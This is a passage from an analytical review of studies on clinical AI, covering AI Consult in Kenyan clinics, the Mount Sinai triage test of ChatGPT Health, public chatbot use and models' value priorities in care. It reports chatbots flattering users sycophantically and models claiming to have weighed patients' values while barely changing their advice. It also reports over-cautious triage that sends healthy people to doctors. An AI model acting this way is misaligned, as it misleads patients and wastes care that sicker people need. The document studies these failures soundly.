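The clinicians' own notes posed more risk than the model's advice. Of the 1,469 notes, 547 (37%) raised a safety concern before anyone consulted the model. The model's advice led clinicians to reduce the risk in 118 of these cases. The article's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its results section reports that 67 were fully mitigated and 51 partly mitigated.

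The two rates of adoption are:

- Harmful advice that reached the final note: 67 ÷ 115 = 58%
- Initial risks that the advice helped to reduce: 118 ÷ 547 = 22%

The denominators aren't directly comparable, because the 115 are responses that contained harmful advice, while the 547 are visits that began with a risk, whether or not the model gave helpful guidance about it. In 362 visits, clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Counting only the visits with helpful guidance gives 118 ÷ (118 + 362), or about 25%, so most of the gap remains.

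Part of the gap probably arises because clinicians can "adopt" bad advice by doing nothing. When the researchers audited the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, for example where the model had endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. To reduce a risk, a clinician has to change her plan, and in 62% of all visits clinicians made no change that the reviewers could trace to the model. Automation bias may explain some of the rest of the gap, but reviewers can't distinguish it from inertia by reading notes.

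Penda's quality team checked what happened to the patients in the 115 cases and found no resulting injuries. But the review covered only the long commentary, which made up 15% of clinicians' requests over the eight months. The one-paragraph summary made up 61%, and its rate of harmful advice could be higher or lower.

### Alerts that come without a request

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to the model and displays a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her plan.

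Korom and colleagues report that much of the work went into setting the assistant's timing and alert thresholds. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early on, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts too often. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting all of them would have changed consultations too drastically, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

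Penda and OpenAI then studied the new version in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who graded the visits. Within each clinic, a random half of the clinicians received the alerts. For the other half, the software computed the alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in.

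Clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so graders still found a treatment error in about half the visits with AI Consult. However, two doctors grading the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained a treatment error.

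These results come from the main study period, after Penda began pushing clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, when clinicians had the alerts without this push, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, offered individual coaching, and tracked the share of each clinician's visits that were "left in red", meaning that the last alert in some category was still red. It showed clinicians their own rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign, and a clinic that installs the software alone should expect a smaller effect.

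The ranking may also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with the software. It uses visits "left in red" as a proxy for ignoring good advice, so it also counts against a clinician who correctly overrules bad advice. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with alerts were leaving no visits in red, which may mean that they had become very careful or that they had stopped disagreeing with the software.

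The study gives reasons to doubt OpenAI's claim, in its announcement *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". Graders found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended green. Even allowing for the graders' disagreements, a green tick did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors.

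Another limitation is that the graders saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the alerts and 490 without. A clinician who always asked about allergies but now also writes down the answer appears to make fewer errors, even though her patients receive the same care. When OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 graded the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

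### What happened to the patients in that study

Penda called patients eight days after a visit to ask how they were, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients in the group with alerts were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Patients were less likely to go elsewhere if their clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), possibly because some patients want an antibiotic they don't need and look for another clinic when they don't get it. If AI Consult improves prescribing, it could therefore increase the share of patients who go elsewhere.

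Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the model's advice had created a new risk. Two patients died, one from each group. The patient in the group with alerts was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Several red alerts recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because pop-ups were unreliable in the first weeks. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose red alerts the study hid. The model identified a danger in both cases, and the failure came at the third stage of the five-stage pathway, between the output and the people who could act on it.

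### The randomised trial

The main outcome in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues was patients' recovery, not the quality of notes. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it.

Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

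Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These counts give a raw odds ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours the group without the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

The two ratios can disagree because the researchers randomised clinical officers, who worked in different clinics and saw different numbers of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with AI Consult will have more failures overall even if the tool helps everywhere. The following invented figures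 show how:

| | Patients without AI | Failures without AI | Patients with AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 70 (1.75%) | 4,000 | 98 (2.45%) |

Patients in the AI group do better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of them attend the clinic where failure is more common. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by giving each clinic its own underlying failure rate. It does the same for each clinical officer, so that a few busy officers with unusual results don't dominate the comparison.

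The adjusted ratio is the fairer of the two, but it depends heavily on the statistical model because there were only 196 failures across 103 officers and 16 clinics, or about two per officer. In a further analysis, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because this kind of analysis pulls the estimate for a clinic with few failures towards the average for all clinics.

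Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. But the group with AI Consult had eight more failures than the other group. The 23% is a statistical model's estimate of the reduction in the odds of failure after adjustment, not a decrease observed in patients.

### Sound advice, partly followed

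The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's own writing. The trial found no clear difference in the measures closer to treatment, which were whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever and how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, which was more than the model fees of 4 cents per consultation.

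The reviewers then examined 1,000 outputs that had come with a red alert. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

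Most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been failures to act fully on sound advice. Even if all 82 outputs that were neutral or worse and all 195 that were fully followed belonged to unjustified decisions, 439 such decisions would remain in which the clinician followed sound advice only partly or not at all. Safe output can therefore still be used poorly, and at Penda the neglect of good advice was a larger problem than unsound advice.

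All 1,000 visits in this sample had a red alert, so the sample would exclude a case of meningitis that the model missed and marked green. The earlier finding of treatment errors in a third of green visits suggests that such misses deserve a separate review.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Many primary-care patients have illnesses that pass whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If AI Consult prevented a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, as in the earlier study, and one such error in 50 led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, too few for this trial to detect.

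Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would then have counted his treatment as a success.

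The setting may also have hidden some benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and an earlier system of fixed reminders had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinicians in the two groups also shared buildings and could talk about cases, which would make the groups more alike. These explanations are all reasonable, but they could be given just as easily if the tool had no effect on patients. The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

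### How much harm the trial could have missed

The trial's designers planned for a large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the researchers assumed they would need 1.5 times as many, and they allowed for losing 10% of patients. On these assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 7,700 patients in total, and the team aimed for 9,000. Detecting a fall to 1.55%, which is what an odds ratio of 0.77 would mean, takes about 45,000, because the difference is squared and sits in the denominator. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer,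 told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. During the trial, 27 patients were hospitalised and 6 died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. If a harm has probability *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about 0.064%, or one patient in 1,560. A serious harm at that rate could have been absent from the trial, but over Penda's 400,000 visits a year it would affect about 250 people.

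The calculation overstates the trial's ability to detect such harms, because it assumes that reviewers would have recognised every one. The researchers lost touch with 90 patients, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the other, and patients who have died or are in hospital may be harder to reach by telephone. Reviewers also had to decide whether the tool had caused an event, which is difficult when the harm results from missing a diagnosis that neither the model nor the clinician considered. Comparing all deaths and hospital stays avoids that judgement, but there were too few for a precise estimate. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction and a near doubling of the odds.

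The article's abstract calls the assistance "safe", but its discussion says the lack of a difference should not be treated as evidence of equal safety. The discussion is correct, because the trial only shows that frequent serious harm is unlikely with one version of the tool, in a well-run urban clinic, over two weeks.

Detecting rarer harms would require someone to check hundreds of thousands of visits in routine use. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In the safety review, Agweyu and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after deployment, but doubt that developers and clinics would do the extra work unless regulation required it.

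## Health chatbots used by patients without a clinician

In Kenya, Penda's clinicians could overrule AI Consult before its advice reached a patient. People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home have no clinician to check its advice, and decide for themselves whether to go to hospital or wait. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week.

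In a post dated 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI suggests using it to understand test results or prepare for an appointment, and says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But the company also says that physicians helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, which is close to triage (sorting patients by how soon they need care).

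At first, only a small group of users had access to ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that it has about 40 million daily users, but Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) attributes that figure to everyone who asks ChatGPT a health question. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to US users in July 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026), ChatGPT can now also use connected medical information in ordinary conversations.

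### The Mount Sinai stress test

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. The researchers varied each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, which produced 960 responses. They changed the patient's race and gender, and whether the vignette mentioned a barrier to care, such as having no insurance, and whether it included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms.

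Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct advice on a four-level scale. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer, with these results:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
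| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The figure in the bottom row, usually rounded to 52%, made headlines. It comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In each of these, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

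After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook cases: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. This lowered the under-triage rate from 52% for the original two scenarios to 17% for all six (33 of 192 responses). Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the share of real emergencies that the tool misses.

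The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses are not independent, since the variants of a vignette describe almost the same patient. A standard correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per vignette and *ρ* measures how alike those responses are, with 1 meaning identical. In the two original emergency scenarios, *ρ* is about 0.6, so with 16 responses per vignette, the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones.

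The asthma failure is still serious. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which, with the patient's poor breathing test result, indicated approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises emergencies with classic signs but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

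The tool also often gave advice that was too urgent. When the right advice was to stay at home, it told the patient to see a doctor in 95% of responses if it had been given no measurements, and in 34% if it had. Most people at home have no blood tests to type in, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. If many users follow such advice, they will take appointments that sicker patients need.

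### Social context and suicidal thoughts

The reassuring remark from family or friends had a measurable effect only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers, where the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, a slim majority that the paper's abstract describes as "most". The remark therefore seems to have made the advice less stable without clearly pushing it in one direction. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level.

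Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. However, in the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the confidence interval for Black patients' odds of under-triage ran from about half to 7.5 times those of White patients. A large disparity could therefore have gone undetected.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show users at high risk of suicide a banner linking to a US crisis line. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. The researchers then tested seven such scenarios, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

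The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had thought of a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. Two scenarios account for 39 of the 41 banners. These counts give little support to the statement by Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, in Mount Sinai's announcement that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". There is much stronger evidence that the banner is unreliable, since normal blood results are no reason to withhold a crisis line. The banner is separate from the model's written reply, and in the first vignette the triage advice was the same with and without it.

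### Did the test format cause the failures?

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a UK publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues had instructed ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, choose one of four letters and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. They did not test other wordings of the prompt. They argued that error rates in actual use are probably no lower, because real users give messier information.

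Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, reply that real users can also answer follow-up questions, which could make the advice better. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% under exam-style conditions and 70.1% when the models received messages written as a patient might write them. The largest effect came from an asthma case that they presented with and without the four-letter choice:

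| Model | Recommended emergency care, letter choice | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

This shows that the format can cause good advice to be recorded as a failure, but not that it explains the Mount Sinai result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran two of the models on 16 of Mount Sinai's own asthma prompts, the ones without measurements, with the letter choice left in. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department all 16 times and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 7 times. ChatGPT Health had chosen it once. The format was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models or from how OpenAI had set up ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the Mount Sinai study log. The claim in the title of Fraile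 Navarro and colleagues' paper, that model capability is not the cause, is therefore too strong.

The replication has other weaknesses. The researchers couldn't access ChatGPT Health, and they used language models to write the scenarios. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers. According to the abstract, every model handled ketoacidosis correctly under all conditions, but on Mount Sinai's ketoacidosis prompts Claude Opus chose the emergency department only 9 times out of 16.

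OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, did substantially better on the company's health evaluations than the version from March. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports OpenAI's claim that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on one of these evaluations. The models have probably improved somewhat since January. But these are OpenAI's own tests, which grade written replies against physicians' criteria, and a good reply helps only if the reader understands it and acts on it.

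### What people do with the answers

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this step with 1,298 UK adults in 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

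The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
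| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Information was lost in both directions. The drop from the first row to the second was largely due to participants leaving out details. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first description was incomplete, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never added the missing symptoms, which a doctor taking a history would have asked about.

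With GPT-4o, the first drop was 29 percentage points and the second, from the conversation to the participant's final answer, was at least 31. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither participant could have detected this inconsistency from a single conversation.

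Participants without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users. They were no better at choosing what to do, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The study therefore shows neither benefit nor harm from using chatbots for that decision, compared with what people already do. The Mount Sinai test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether someone with asthma would have chosen better without ChatGPT Health.

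The models in Bean and colleagues' study are now old, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, but that needs to be tested with people, because the usual substitutes, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted the results poorly. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. When language models played the patients, they chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their scores were only weakly related to those of real people in the same scenarios. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' patient-style messages are also a substitute for real users.

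### Engagement and friction

Good care sometimes means telling people something they don't want to hear, or ending the conversation so that they go to hospital. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) call this friction and argue that it conflicts with the interests of companies that want people to keep using their products. Their main concern is mental health. A chatbot that keeps reassuring an anxious person may please them each time while helping them avoid what they fear. The harm could build up over months even if no single message would trigger a safety filter.

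In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes that chatbot companies owe users a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation doctors and lawyers have to act in their clients' best interests. A company could still try to keep users engaged, but only where this served the users. Erickson recognises that a strict duty could override users' own choices, and wants the chatbot to advise and warn but refuse only extreme requests.

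Evidence supports part of this case. Williams and colleagues cite studies in which leading models remained sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and others in which models missed signs of suicide risk. They also refer to lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, although a lawsuit's claims are allegations until a court rules on them. Neither paper measures whether the pursuit of engagement causes these failures. Even a company with no interest in how long users stay could produce sycophantic models by training them on people's ratings of single answers, since people tend to like agreement.

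Engagement incentives alone don't explain the Mount Sinai results well either. ChatGPT Health advised most people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, which looks more like caution than a design meant to prolong the conversation. Bean and colleagues note that developers may have a reason to make chatbots too cautious. A better test would compare versions of one model trained with and without engagement signals, and follow their users for months.

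### Alignment plausibility

Williams and colleagues propose that developers of health chatbots should have to show "alignment plausibility". They model it on biological plausibility, the explanation of how a treatment or test is supposed to work that developers include when they ask a regulator for approval. A chatbot's developer would have to explain three things, which correspond to the ethical codes, training and supervision of human therapists:

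- Stated values. The developer writes down what the system should do, in enough clinical detail to guide it. "Be helpful" is too general, whereas "do not give reassurance that reinforces avoidance" can be taught and tested.
- Training towards those values. Clinicians help judge the model's answers, so that training rewards appropriate friction as well as helpfulness. The developer measures at each stage whether the values have taken hold.
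- Oversight in use. The developer tracks how conversations develop over weeks, looks for signs such as growing dependency, and has a procedure for reporting and correcting harm.

The explanation would cover the whole product, including its filters and interface, for a defined use and population. It would also need evidence from before and after release that the product follows its stated values.

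However, a plausible explanation is not evidence of benefit. The Kenyan trial, of which Mateen was senior author, found that recorded decisions improved but did not establish that patients benefited. OpenAI already gave much of a plausible explanation for ChatGPT Health in its launch post. It named appropriate escalation of care as a priority, said that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's outputs over 600,000 times, and described an evaluation based on physicians' criteria. A few days later, the product's advice to people with a dangerous asthma attack was to see a doctor within two days.

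Full conformity to good values would not show that people are better off, even if, as Williams and colleagues could answer, OpenAI's stated values were too general and proper oversight would have caught the problem. In Bean's study, a model could follow every rule about honesty and urgency and still fail because the user left out a symptom or picked the wrong suggestion. It is therefore hard to accept that the three parts together are enough to justify trust unless the evidence includes what happens to users. The proposal also leaves the choice of metrics largely to developers, who could choose ones that their products will pass.

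The proposal is more convincing as an addition to outcome studies. Trials of ordinary size miss rare harms, and a company may replace its model before a trial of the old one ends. A regulator then needs a reason to believe the evidence still applies, and a documented account of values, training and oversight would at least show what has changed.

Williams and colleagues report that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration treats general-purpose AI used for a medical purpose as potentially a medical device. They say developers must either prevent people from seeking health support through such products or show that the products are safe for that use. If regulation depends on how a product is actually used, stating that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment may not be enough to avoid regulation.

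Blocking health questions and demonstrating safety are both difficult. To block health questions, a company would have to recognise them in ordinary conversation, where a question about tiredness might concern work, a new baby or anaemia. Blocking would also send people back to search engines, and Bean's participants chose the right course of action no more often with those than with chatbots. To demonstrate safety, a company would have to decide which uses to test, which has become harder since OpenAI brought medical records into everyday chats.

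## Language models facing conflicts of values in care

ChatGPT Health told some patients with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor within two days, and physicians could say that this was wrong. Other decisions in care have no single right answer. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can have more chemotherapy, which would give her about nine months, much of it spent ill or in hospital. Or she can have hospice care at home, which would give her about six fairly comfortable months. Even if both forecasts are exactly right, patients in her position will choose differently because they disagree about whether the extra time matters more than being comfortable at home. A more accurate model can't resolve that disagreement, and any recommendation puts one value ahead of another.

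Medical ethics commonly sorts these values into four principles:

- Autonomy means respecting the patient's wishes.
- Beneficence means acting in the patient's best interest.
- Non-maleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm.
- Justice means balancing one patient's good fairly against the good of others.

The framework deliberately does not rank its principles. If the woman asks for chemotherapy and her doctor expects it to ruin her last months, autonomy supports giving it, while non-maleficence supports hospice care instead.

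### Inferring priorities from choices

Asking a model what it values is a poor test, because models often choose differently from the values they profess, and so do doctors. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, therefore work backwards from decisions. Their instrument, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. The method has five steps:

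1. For each principle, the researchers tag each option +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.
2. They subtract one option's tags from the other's, which gives a difference Δ between −2 and +2 for each principle. They exclude cases in which one option is better all round, so every choice gives something up.
3. A doctor or a model chooses an option without seeing the tags.
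4. A statistical model finds the four weights *w* that best explain the choices across all 50 cases:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*ₐΔₐ + *w*ᵦΔᵦ + *w*ₙΔₙ + *w*ⱼΔⱼ

5. A further formula turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%, where *T* is a constant (0.262) that the researchers set using simulated decision-makers with known priorities:

share of a principle = exp(*w* ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(*w* ÷ *T*) over all four principles

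In the cancer example, suppose chemotherapy promotes autonomy and violates non-maleficence, and the hospice does the reverse. The difference between chemotherapy and the hospice is then +2 on autonomy and −2 on non-maleficence. A doctor with a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.1 on non-maleficence has log-odds of 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is a 69% chance of recommending chemotherapy. If her other weights are 0.3 for beneficence and 0.1 for justice, her shares are 53% for autonomy, 25% for beneficence and 11% for each of the others. A doctor who favoured none of the four values would have 25% for each.

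Twenty-five US physicians each answered all 50 cases once, and 12 language models each answered them ten times. The physicians often disagreed, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the cases. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, patients who all consult one model will nearly all hear the same view, whereas they would hear both views if they consulted different doctors.

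They may not notice, because the models' written answers usually discussed the values on both sides before recommending the same option as before.

As a group, the physicians gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models had priorities at least as close to the physicians' pooled profile as those of most individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%.

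However, falling within the physicians' range is a lenient test because the range is wide. Some of that spread is probably noise, since the method could distinguish only 11 of the 25 physicians' priorities from an even split. The tags are also debatable. When eight physicians tagged the cases afresh, pairs of them agreed on an average of 59% of the tags. With the new tags, the leading principle changed for six of the 12 models, but the models furthest from the physicians were mostly the same. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 decides differently from these physicians than that it ranks any particular principle first. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and OpenAI funded part of the research.

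### When the patient states a preference

A model's default priorities would matter less if it adjusted them to each patient. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models do this, using two cases based on care notes for Medicaid patients, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each version of a case included either one of 12 statements by the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

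| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 points | 62.5% |

In these two cases, the choice of model affected the recommendation more than a typical statement from the patient did. GPT-5.2 started 1.5 points above Claude and Gemini, and no model moved that much on average when the patient spoke.

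All four models reported in every trial that they had acknowledged the patient's values, yet their recommendations shifted only modestly. Basu calls this contrast a form of misalignment, but a small shift can be correct. For example, a patient with chest discomfort who dislikes medical procedures may still need a heart test. Claude and Gemini also had little room to become more conservative, since they started one point above the bottom of the scale. The failure is clearer when a recommendation does not change or moves in the wrong direction, as Gemini's did for three in every eight statements with an expected direction.

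Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the chest-discomfort case. Two raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%. One made the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other made it disclose its default leaning before and after it took the patient's preferences into account. Only eight statements had an expected direction, so the improvement was a single statement, which chance could explain. Asking the model to list the patient's values first made its recommendations slightly less responsive. A second pass by an "ethics auditor" changed nothing. The models produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked whether a "4" was really more aggressive than a "3".

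### When the person asking is not the patient

The person asking a language model about a patient's care is often the patient's parent or adult child. Under American Medical Association guidance, people who decide for a patient should follow the patient's known wishes or, if those are unknown, the patient's best interests, so a relative's own preference is not enough. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep giving sound advice when a caregiver prefers a worse option.

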